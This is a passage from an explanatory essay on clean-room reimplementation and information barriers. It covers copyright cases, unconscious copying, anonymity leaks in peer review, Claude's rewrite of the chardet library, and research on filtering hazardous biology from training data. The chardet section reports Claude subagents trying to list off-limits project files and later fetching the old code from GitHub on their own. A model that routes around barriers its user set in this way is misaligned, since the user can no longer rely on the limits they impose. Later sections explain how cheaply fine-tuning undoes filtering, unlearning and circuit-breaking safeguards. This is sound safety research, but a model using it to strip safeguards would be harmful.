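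Writers have sometimes done better with contract claims. Matthew and Aaron Benay's agent submitted their screenplay, *The Last Samurai*, to a production company, which turned it down and later made a film with the same title and a similar premise. The Benays lost their copyright claim, but the Ninth Circuit let them proceed with a claim for breach of an implied contract. Juries and appeals courts have continued to side with the studios on copyright. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict clearing Apple and the director M. Night Shyamalan of copying an independent filmmaker's work for the series *Servant*, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Affirms Verdict Clearing Shyamalan Of Infringement*.

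### A story idea posted by a fan

J. Michael Straczynski, who created the science-fiction series *Babylon 5*, discussed it with fans online while making it. During work on the second season, he was developing a story about a man who discovers that his memory has been erased and that he used to be a murderer. A fan who didn't know about the story posted a suggestion with much the same premise.

Straczynski shelved the story for about a year. He revived it after the fan gave him a signed and notarised statement of what had happened, and it became the episode "Passing Through Gethsemane". He later said the episode might never have been made if the fan had been less reasonable.

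No mail room could have returned this suggestion unread, because Straczynski had to read it to know what it was. He already had the idea, but anyone who compared the dates of the post and the episode would have suspected that he took it from the fan. The policy therefore harmed someone who had worked independently, and he escaped the problem only through a stranger's goodwill. If he had lodged a dated outline with someone outside the production before he went online, he would have had evidence that did not depend on the fan.

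### Copying without knowing it

Straczynski remembered having the idea first, but George Harrison apparently did not know where part of "My Sweet Lord" came from. The song, released in 1970, has nearly the same melody as "He's So Fine", a number one hit for the Chiffons in the United States in 1963. Both songs repeat one short musical phrase and then another, in the same order, and share a small ornamental note.

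In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), Judge Richard Owen did not believe that Harrison had copied deliberately. He concluded that Harrison's subconscious knew the combination of musical phrases would work because it "already had worked in a song his conscious mind did not remember", and he held that this was still infringement. Nobody could observe Harrison's subconscious, so Owen inferred the copying from access and similarity, as a court would with deliberate copying. The two phrases are short and simple enough that another songwriter could have combined them independently. But psychologists have since shown in experiments that people do mistake remembered material for their own ideas.

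Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989) had people in groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Afterwards, each person tried to recall their own answers and then to produce new ones that nobody in the group had mentioned. Although they were told not to repeat other people's answers, roughly 3 to 9 percent of responses did, depending on the task. People most often repeated the person who had spoken just before them, perhaps because they were busy preparing their own answer and did not properly register who said what.

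The two later tasks test different things. If someone recalls another person's answer as her own, she has mistaken its source. If she offers "tennis" as a new sport after someone else has said it, she has failed to recognise it as old, but she might have thought of it without hearing it, since it is an obvious answer. This error still matters for submission policies, because a writer who honestly denies having met an idea before may be making it too.

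Later experiments found similar errors with longer delays and more creative tasks. Brown and Halliday (1991) found more unintentional copying after a week than on the same day. Stark and Perfect (2006) asked people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, and then to improve some of the group's ideas. A week later, people were especially likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they had worked on improving it. A producer who suggests changes to a script before rejecting it may later make the same mistake.

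Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) found that people copied fewer ideas when the experimenters made them think carefully about where each one came from. But this works only for ideas whose source people can still remember. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) showed participants drawings of imaginary creatures and then asked them to design their own. The participants tended to reuse features such as antennae and tails, and telling them to make their creatures as different as possible from the examples did not reduce the effect.

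These percentages are not estimates of how often screenwriters copy scripts. The participants were mostly students doing short exercises with little at stake, while a screenwriter may work on a script for years, with more time both to check it and to forget where an idea came from. But the experiments do suggest that people can't reliably avoid copying what they have seen, even when they try. This is a good reason for clean rooms to choose programmers who haven't seen the original code, and a reason to doubt GNU's more lenient rule for those who only vaguely remember it. It also supports refusing to read a script at all.

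### Hiding the author's name from reviewers

In double-blind peer review, authors remove their names from a paper before reviewers assess it, so that a famous name or university does not influence the verdict. This hides only the authors' identities. Reviewers still have to see the paper's topic, methods, writing style and references, which can all point to its authors.

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2018), Claire Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three computer science conferences in 2016 whether they could guess who wrote the papers. Between 74 and 90 percent of the reviews, depending on the conference, contained no correct guess. Reviewers who considered themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than others, but were no more likely to be right.

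The failure rate on this measure was therefore between 10 and 26 percent of reviews. This is unusually good evidence for an information barrier because the total number of reviews is known. The share of papers affected can be higher, since a paper usually has several reviewers. If three reviewers guessed independently, at least one would identify an author for between 27 and 59 percent of papers. The true share is probably lower than that, because correct guesses are likely to cluster on papers from well-known groups, but some reviewers may have had suspicions they did not write down.

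Reviewers can also look a paper up, because many conferences let authors post a version online with their names on it before or during the review. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two computer science conferences held in 2021, including the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in its field. More than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Some may have wanted only to find related work, and not every search would have revealed the authors. But people may be reluctant to admit to such a search even in an anonymous survey, so the true figure could be higher. The barrier depends on reviewers choosing not to search, since the conference can't control what else is online.

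Software can use the same clues more systematically. Leonard Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a neural network to identify a paper's author from its text and the names in its references. It was right for up to 73 percent of papers in tests with as many as 2,000 candidate authors. A real conference may have many more possible authors, including newcomers with no earlier papers to compare, so the program would probably do worse there. But language models have improved a lot since 2023, and a reviewer who already suspects a few research groups would not need to search the whole field. Removing names and obvious self-references therefore probably protects authors less well than it did when Le Goues and colleagues ran their survey.

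In November 2025 the barrier failed because of a software fault. OpenReview, a website that many computer science conferences use to manage peer review, exposed the names of authors, reviewers and the senior academics who oversee the reviewers. Anyone who found the fault could look up identities without inferring them from the papers. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour of a report on 27 November, but by then people had collected and shared some of the names.

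Nobody could have predicted this fault from the 2016 survey. A reviewer's guess usually affects one paper and may be wrong, whereas the fault gave definite answers about thousands of papers at once. If only one reviewer has guessed an author's name, the organisers can find another who hasn't. After a failure on this scale, they can't easily tell which reviewers still don't know the names. A barrier can therefore have a low average leak rate for years even though a single fault could expose everything behind it.

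Authors could also find out who had criticised their papers, and might then press those reviewers to raise their scores. The International Conference on Learning Representations, which was in the middle of its reviewing, restored the reviews and scores from before authors and reviewers began their discussion, and assigned new senior academics to the papers. The older scores served much the same purpose as evidence that prosecutors seal before a witness gives compelled testimony, but they are useful only if nobody had exploited the fault before the reviewers submitted them.

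## Can a language model do clean-room work?

Clean rooms work best with people who have never seen the original program. Many programmers now have a language model write their code, and the original can influence what the model writes in two ways. In context exposure, the original's text is in the context window while the model works. In training exposure, the text was in the training data and affected the weights before the project began. A model trained on much of the world's public code may have been trained on the program it is supposed to replace. A developer can prevent context exposure by controlling which files and websites the model may open, but this does not remove training exposure, which is a form of contamination.

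### The chardet rewrite

Chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting Mozilla's encoding detector to Python. It was under the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms, and that licence kept it out of Python's standard library. In early March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for over 12 years, released version 7.0.0 under the more permissive MIT licence. He presented it as a complete rewrite. Claude had written the code, and the work took five days.

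Blanchard later went through the transcripts and published a post, *Everything Claude Saw*, that logs each time Claude had opened the old code. He also put the transcripts online, so outsiders can check this barrier much more easily than a corporate clean room.

Blanchard had tried to approximate a clean room: he wrote the specification and Claude built from it. Claude started in an empty project folder, with instructions not to use code under the LGPL or the related GPL and not to look at the existing chardet code. It could run version-control commands freely but needed his permission for anything else. On the first day, 25 February, a subagent (a helper that the main model starts for a smaller task) tried to list every file in his copy of the old project. He refused, and refused again when it tried to list the folder above. The attempts stopped after he moved the new project elsewhere on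 his computer.

Old code still entered Claude's sessions, partly because Blanchard asked for it. In two of the five sessions covered by his detailed entries, he told Claude to fetch a file that sorts encodings into eras, so that the new version would classify them the same way. In another he pointed it to two files he had written almost entirely himself, which prepare training data. On 26 February he asked for a comparison with earlier versions, and Claude opened a file from each of two old releases to check how to call their functions.

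The most serious exposure came on 27 February. Blanchard wanted the new version to accept the old version's optional settings, and subagents looked up on their own how the old code handled them. They fetched two complete files from GitHub, a public code-hosting site, so moving the local folder made no difference. One of them, the 567-line universaldetector.py, contains parts of the design that go back to Mozilla, including the way the program compares its detectors' confidence. Blanchard calls this "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid".

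The project's dated history shows that Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier, so the file can't have influenced that version through the context window. This record serves the same purpose as the evidence that prosecutors seal before a witness testifies, and neither covers later work. Blanchard also points out that Git, the version-control program, attributes 510 of the file's 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. But Git credits each line to whoever last changed it, so these figures may understate how much of the file's design Blanchard inherited.

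### What Claude could recall

Blanchard also checked whether Claude had seen the old chardet in training. He asked it to describe the old chardet in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or running any commands. Claude described the hierarchy of detectors, the tables that check whether a sequence of bytes is valid in a given encoding, and the character statistics used to choose between the remaining candidates. It followed two bytes through the tables for three encodings, ruled one out, and explained how the statistics would be used to decide between the other two.

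He also found errors in the description when he compared it with version 5.2.0, the latest release when Claude was in training. Claude got the class hierarchy wrong, left out several detectors and gave the wrong formula for the program's confidence score for UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web. It also invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for states that have only numbers in the real code.

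These errors suggest that Claude could not have reproduced the source code reliably, although one attempt is little evidence of what other prompts might produce. The errors matter much less if the aim is to keep out a method, since a human engineer who could describe a competitor's program this well would not be allowed on a clean team.

Blanchard was contaminated too. He says letting Claude write the code kept his own habits out of it, which may be true of the wording. But when he chose the requirements, he knew the old design had failed because each new language meant another detector running on every byte of the text. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel, while the new one passes the text through 12 stages that narrow down the candidates. Knowing what to avoid probably helped him get such a different design.

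### The argument over the licence

Pilgrim argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the licensed code. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*).

Blanchard conceded that the strict separation of a traditional clean room "did not exist here". He argued that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that new code does not derive from the old, and that he could show this by measuring the result. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, also quotes him as saying that he had started with "no access to the old source tree". His own log later contradicted this, at least for the project as a whole. The statement resembles the certificates that law firms sign for a screened lawyer,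 which can be sincere and still wrong, but here there were transcripts to check it against.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to carry that licence. He noted that nobody had identified protected expression from the earlier versions in the new one. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the lawyer Meeker writes that this is probably right as a matter of copyright. The courts took the same approach with Altai, clearing its rewritten program while assuming that the company had access to the original.

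Meeker also suggests that AI can act as a neutral party in clean-room work, between the person who writes the specification and the person who builds the product. This would suit a model that did not know the original, but Claude could describe chardet from memory, so it was not neutral in this sense.

### How much a low similarity score proves

Blanchard's main measurement came from JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. It turns each program into a sequence of basic elements, or tokens, and looks for sequences that both programs share. Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, it found an average similarity of 0.04 percent and a maximum of 1.30 percent. The three matching passages totaled 47 tokens: import statements, the setup of a command-line tool, and a list of language codes that happened to match the pattern of unrelated settings.

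The average is not very informative, because version 6.0.0 had about 293,000 lines, most of them generated, and version 7.0.0 had about 4,000. Between versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 the average was only 3.3 percent, even though Blanchard had carried the detection code forward unchanged, but the maximum there was 80 percent. A maximum of 1.30 percent is therefore much better evidence than the average that Claude did not copy the old wording on any scale.

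A second tool, Copydetect, compares individual files and found a 10 percent overlap between the new detector file and universaldetector.py, which the subagents had read. Some of the overlap is the public interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose. The rest includes a way of counting null bytes and a table of equivalent encodings, both of which Blanchard says anyone could arrive at independently. But according to his log, the subagents had extracted a table of encoding names from universaldetector.py, so Claude probably did not work out the new table independently.

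A program can also derive from another without sharing its wording. Corbet gives the example of a model translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A similarity checker would find little in common, but most people would still say that the translation was derived from the original.

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested this with six other Python projects. They gave coding agents the original code and asked for a rewrite that still passed a fixed set of tests. Of 54 rewrites with a new architecture, 42 scored below 25 percent similarity to the original on JPlag. Twenty-two scored no higher than 10.5 percent, the highest score between rewrites of different projects. A low score is therefore quite likely even when the agent has seen the original code. None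 of the 54 scored below 1.8 percent, so chardet's result is unusual compared with these rewrites, but six projects are too few to show how unusual.

The scores also varied greatly between runs. On one project, three runs by the same agent with the same instructions scored 48.2, 2.2 and 38.7 percent. For every combination of project and agent, at least one of three runs scored below 25 percent. A developer could repeat the rewrite and publish the version with the lowest score, and readers couldn't tell.

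The researchers then looked for more durable traces, such as the outside libraries a program uses and its distinctive constants. The rewrites shared many more of these with the originals than unrelated projects did. But one of the researchers had written an independent version of each project from a description of what it should do. Those versions contained about 50 percent of the original's distinctive details, compared with 45 percent for the rewrites. As with Davidian's microcode, the task itself accounted for much of the resemblance. There was only one independent version per project, and the researcher extended all six versions after seeing the first results, so a better test may still exist.

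In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a procedure closer to a clean room. An agent broke a program into descriptions of its behaviour and a set of tests. The researchers then hid the source, and the agent rebuilt the program from the descriptions. The best detector that worked on the whole benchmark scored 0.66 at telling pairs of programs with a shared source from other pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranked the true source first among 20 candidates for 22 percent of the rewrites. For only 1 percent was the source also more similar to the rewrite than independent programs of the same kind were.

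Hu and colleagues count all these rewrites as derived because the descriptions came from the source. They may not count as derived under copyright law, since Phoenix's BIOS also came from a specification that somebody wrote after reading IBM's code. Hiding the source only kept it out of the model's context. The original projects were real, and the model may have trained on many of them.

Because the finished code is weak evidence, Moumoula and colleagues recommend keeping the prompts, the logs and a record of which files the agent could open. Blanchard's transcripts, for example, revealed a 567-line exposure that JPlag's score didn't indicate. But such records begin when the project does, so they can't show what the model learned in training.

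### What the courts have decided

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, no court has ruled on whether a program counts as independent creation if someone made it by giving an AI system the original and asking for a new version. Anthropic, which develops Claude, faced this question when the source code of its Claude Code leaked. Its takedown requests worked against direct copies, but versions people had rewritten with AI stayed online.

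A September 2026 ruling in a closely related case did not decide the issue of training exposure. Anonymous programmers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, which had trained models on public code from GitHub, alleging that the models produced code similar to theirs without their names and copyright notices. While the appeal was pending, the digital rights group EFF (2025) explained that the programmers did not claim that the new code infringed their copyright. They relied only on a law against removing copyright information, which courts had generally applied to existing works, not to new ones that never carried the information.

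The Ninth Circuit rejected the programmers' claim (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). It also held that they had not given proper notice of a separate theory about what went into the models (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*). OpenAI and Microsoft's win therefore does not establish that a model trained on a program can write an independent replacement for it.

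### A compiler written offline

Anthropic had used the term "clean room" more confidently a few weeks before the chardet release. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of Rust code and could compile Linux for three types of processor. Carlini called it a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access during development.

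The agents did have GCC, an established free compiler, to test against. When their compiler failed to build a working Linux, they used GCC to compile most of the files and their own compiler for the rest. If the result still failed, the mistake was in the files their compiler had handled. This use of GCC is compatible with a clean room because it reveals only whether the output works, much like the tests that Wine's contributors run on Windows.

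The weakness was what Claude had already learned. Chris Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, examined the published code and recognised much of the design, having built Clang, a C compiler based on a set of compiler components called LLVM. The new compiler used LLVM's names for some operations, such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg. Lattner concluded that LLVM and GCC were clearly in the training data and that Claude had "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He also mentioned others' reports that some standard files closely resembled existing ones.

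The names are good evidence of exposure to LLVM, because a C compiler doesn't require a programmer to name an operation GetElementPtr. They are weaker evidence of copying from LLVM's source code, since its documentation uses the same names. Lattner's claim about translation goes further, and a measured comparison with LLVM and GCC would make it more convincing.

Lattner finds it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for learning from earlier ones, and says he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. This is a fair defence of the compiler, but it doesn't justify calling it clean-room work. A clean team would normally exclude a programmer who had studied GCC's source, even if that programmer worked on a computer with no internet connection. Carlini's barrier may have prevented every leak during the project, but it could not undo contamination from pretraining.

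A model is less likely to have trained on a program's source code if that code is secret. PhotoCraft, an AI-built imitation of Adobe Photoshop released in October 2026, instructs its contributors and their agents never to copy Adobe's code. Adobe does not publish the source of current versions, so a model has probably seen much less of it than of GCC's. The model may still have learned from leaked code, or from what people wrote after reverse-engineering Photoshop. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that unless developers disclose their training data, "every AI clean room may be at least a little dirty". PhotoCraft also deliberately copies much of Photoshop's menus and layout, which could infringe even if none of the code is copied.

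### Cohen's comparison

We cannot tell from a project's records what a model would have written if the original had never been in its training data. Cohen addresses this with a hypothetical clean-room world, in which the developer trains the model without the work or anything derived from it. If a user's chance of copying in that world is at most β, whichever work the developer leaves out, a clean training method keeps the user's chance of copying in the real world at or below κ.

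Cohen proved that differentially private training can provide this guarantee. Such training adds random noise to limit the influence of each document. Adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The training data must also be "golden", which means that no more than one document in it stems from any particular copyrighted work. If *N* is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on, the limit is:

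κ = (*e*^ε × *N* + 1) × β + *N* × δ

Suppose that ε is 1, δ is 0, the data draw on 1,000 copyrighted works, and the user has at most a one-in-a-million chance of copying in the clean-room world. Removing one work from golden data removes at most one document, so the real chance of copying that work is at most *e*, or about 2.72, times as high. Over 1,000 works, these chances add up to at most about 2,718 in a million. Works outside the data add at most one more in a million. κ is therefore about 0.27 percent, or roughly one in 370.

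The limit grows in proportion to the number of works. With 200,000 works it would be 54 percent, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Cohen's illustration is too optimistic. In it, someone writing a wedding toast accepts a 10 percent risk, with ε at 5 and 200,000 works, and Cohen puts the necessary β at about one in a million. The formula gives about three in a billion. Cohen notes that adding up the risks is very pessimistic, because most works have nothing to do with what a particular user is writing.

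The guarantee depends on someone who can tell which texts stem from which works. It also depends on a user whose β really is that small, and nobody can check this, including the user. Cohen believes that careful people can avoid copying works they know well, but admits to having no good explanation for this. The experiments on unconscious copying are a reason to doubt that they can.

Ordinary pretraining data are also far from golden. Chardet alone has had at least 19 versions, so a model trained on public code was probably trained on much of Chardet's code many times. Cohen considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough for pretraining, but thinks one with tens of thousands of items is feasible for fine-tuning. The guarantee would then cover only the fine-tuning data, and the model could still copy what it had learned in pretraining.

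Even a model that satisfied Cohen's definition in full could still explain to anyone who asked how chardet works.

The comparison behind the definition would still be a good way to find out how much training on chardet contributed to the rewrite. Someone could give Blanchard's instructions several times each to Claude and to an otherwise identical model that had never trained on chardet or anything derived from it. If both produced equally good detectors with similar designs, the old code in the training data probably made little difference. Nobody appears to have tried this, and pretraining a large model again would be very expensive.

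## What does filtering a model's training data remove, and does the gap last?

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared language models that were identical except for their training data. They trained one on ordinary web text and the others on the same text without most of the documents related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small for a commercial system but large enough to learn some biology.

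The researchers tested for dangerous knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to the dangerous ones. A model that scores badly probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too, though a low score doesn't prove it.

### From a word list to a new model

The filter began with scientific papers that experts had chosen as close to the subject. A large language model went through about 15,000 of them and listed technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

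Software then searched all 410 million documents in the main training text for these terms. The strict version of the filter deleted every document that contained two or more of them, which was 8.42 percent of the total. A more lenient version ran those documents through a classifier (a small model trained to sort documents) and kept the ones scored as harmless.

The researchers then trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last 50 billion came from a selection with more science, which they also filtered. They repeated some documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

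Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation, even when the classifier checked the flagged documents in both stages. Training from scratch is the expensive part, and it is necessary because deleting a document does not change a model that has already learned from it. The team's computing contract for pretraining was $476,000, and a leading commercial model would cost far more.

### What the filtered models lost

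Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when shown only the answer options. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the strictly filtered one 35 percent.

They also ran a harder test that compares the probability the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options side by side. Filtering lowered the score from 36 to 24 percent, which is no better than guessing. The filter removed all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on this test, but less than half of it on the first. Some of the filtered model's remaining success on multiple-choice questions may come from test-taking tricks that the researchers had not managed to exclude.

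General ability hardly changed. The average score on four broad tests was 56.1 percent without filtering, 55.5 percent with the strict filter, and 57.9 percent when the researchers used the word list for the main text and the classifier for the final stage. Differences this small may only reflect variation between training runs. Filtering may also have removed some harmless specialist knowledge that broad tests would miss, because the word list included terms as general as "bioinformatics".

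The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. With the abstract in the context window, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. This seriously limits what filtering can achieve for a model with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, but a beginner might not understand it alone.

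A company that keeps a model on its own servers could benefit from this limit. It could connect the model to a restricted library for trusted scientists and give everyone else the same model without the library.

Another method, circuit breaking, is extra training that disrupts how a finished model processes an unwanted subject. It did make the models worse at using supplied documents. Combining it with filtering generally worked better than using either alone, but every combination failed when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on the subject and gave it the documents.

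### The documents a filter misses

In a test that included web documents, the *Deep Ignorance* word list caught 98 percent of the targeted material (its recall), and 44 percent of what it removed was targeted material (its precision).

Suppose a collection contains 500,000 targeted documents. With 98 percent recall, the filter removes 490,000 of them and leaves 10,000 in the training text. With 44 percent precision, those 490,000 are 44 percent of everything the filter removes, so it removes about 1.1 million documents (490,000 ÷ 0.44), and roughly 620,000 of them are harmless.

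A developer who wants to keep more of the harmless text can add a classifier. If this raised precision to 80 percent but lowered recall to 90 percent, the filter would remove only 562,500 documents, of which 112,500 would be harmless. But it would miss 50,000 targeted documents, five times as many as before. This is why O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much.

The word list's precision on real web text was probably much lower than 44 percent. More than a third of the test documents were on target, a far higher share than on the web, so the list had fewer chances to flag harmless ones. When the researchers used the classifier with a high threshold for removal, the filter took out only 0.94 percent of the main training text, compared with 8.42 percent for the word list. If the classifier was about right, only one in nine of the documents that the word list removed was on target.

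The recall figure may also be too high, because the targeted documents in the test were mostly papers from the same expert collection that supplied the word list, or AI-written adaptations of those papers. The list may miss more documents that discuss the subject in other words.

The number of documents a filter misses also doesn't measure how much a model learns from them. A model would learn less from ten thousand copies of one encyclopedia entry than from a hundred good textbooks.

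### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents is crude. If an article about growing vegetables has one paragraph on food poisoning, the filter has to keep or delete the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving its knowledge of the neighbouring subject of biology.

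A classifier first labeled each token as medical or not based on its context, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. In the milder version, the model could read them but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, the researchers replaced them with a placeholder.

With the placeholder, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both effects were larger in larger models. Extra computation brings ever smaller improvements, so even a moderate difference in how well two models predict text can correspond to an enormous difference in computation. The factor of 7,000 therefore doesn't show that the model knew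 almost nothing about medicine.

Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, except that token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology. When asked open-ended medical questions, one filtered model answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

A model that answers like this could still harm someone who believes it, so a developer would also want it to decline such questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model that had seen placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused few others. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

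### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Token filtering still depends on labels, and a passage the classifier misses trains the model as usual. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method meant to reduce the effect of missed labels. It keeps the unwanted text in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for it.

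When the training program reaches a passage labelled as being about the unwanted subject, it updates only the reserved weights. For passages clearly about something else, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. For passages with no clear label, it can update all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works when some passages on the unwanted subject are left unlabelled, because the reserved part of the network starts to specialise in that subject early in training. After that, the unlabelled passages also change mostly the reserved weights, apparently because the network already relies on those weights for such text. The researchers checked this by measuring how strongly each kind of passage changed each part of the network.

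They estimated the benefit by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Larger models retained less Spanish, but the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

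Shilov and colleagues also tried to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, their method left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Biology turns up in articles on other topics, so a filter that works article by article leaves some of it in. Their method reduced training efficiency on general knowledge by 5 to 6 percent.

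Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language. By switching modules on and off, they got much the same results as from five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. When they labelled only part of the text, their method removed the subjects far better than filtering did. It still matched filtering closely in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

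This is closer to a law firm's screen than to a clean room. The developer's systems learn the hazardous material, so the developer has to keep the full version away from people who should not have it. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory might reasonably get that version. But the developer can no longer say that the model never trained on the material.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model on text that the developer left out. How well filtering works for these open-weight models therefore depends on how much time, money and data it takes to put the knowledge back.

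Unlearning, an alternative to filtering that takes less compute, tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. One common method, RMU, trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless activity inside the network, while the network processes other text as before. The model then does badly on tests of that subject, but much of the knowledge seems to survive. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model that had unlearned biology matched the unfiltered model on biology again after 50 steps of fine-tuning. A model trained without the biology articles took 325 steps, and models trained with either the strict filter or selective gradient masking took 350.

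Other researchers had usually undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for much longer, on 305 million tokens from papers on the subject. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the comparison models with other safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it soon undid circuit breaking, so a company adapting a model to its own work could remove that safeguard by accident.

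Running 10,000 training steps costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak obstacle and expect good text to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and papers, which cover several subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce. The argument that good text is hard to get is stronger for scarce expertise than for facts already in published papers.

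In other studies, the gap left by filtering closed much sooner. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering took only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning text to undo as unlearning did, though replacing single tokens with placeholders took 13 times as much. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training text of a model with about 1 billion parameters. After training on only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. In the Wikipedia experiment, the same kind of recovery took 85 million tokens of biology text.

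These studies differ in what they count as recovery, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, so it had little practice with research papers. A small sample of papers may teach a model how they are usually written before it learns much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers, a measure that is less sensitive to style. So the effect of filtering seems to last longer than that of unlearning, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 1.5 to more than ten times as long.

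Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the gap last longer by filtering the text and also using some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They took one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. Their largest model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general performance hardly suffered. The advantage was about threefold in the smallest model and grew with each increase in size, so it may be greater in even larger models.

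But 2 million tokens is still roughly the length of 20 books, and after longer fine-tuning, the model did no worse on medical questions than one trained with token filtering. The method also uses the excluded documents in training, so although the gap is harder to close, a developer can no longer say that the model never saw them.

### No information, but quick to learn

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a developer cannot establish that a gap will last by showing that the filter missed nothing.

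In the best case, a developer leaves out every document in a hazardous collection, and the remaining text does not depend in any way on what that collection contained. The finished weights then provably contain no information about the excluded documents, which means the mutual information between the two is zero. But this only makes the model independent of that collection. It may have learned related things from the permitted text, and the proof does not establish a minimum time for learning the rest.

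Gary Davidian was in a similar position when he wrote NEC's replacement microcode so quickly. He knew how microcode works but had not seen Intel's version.

Rosati and colleagues give a small mathematical example of a model whose answers contain no information about the right ones, but which learns its task perfectly in one training step. The model receives a number *x*, which is either 1 or −1, and has to return the same number. It calculates *a* × *x*, where *a* is its only weight. At first *a* is 0, so the model always answers 0. Training reduces the error, (*a* − 1)² ÷ 2. At *a* = 0 the slope of this error is −1, so a single step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model is then right every time.

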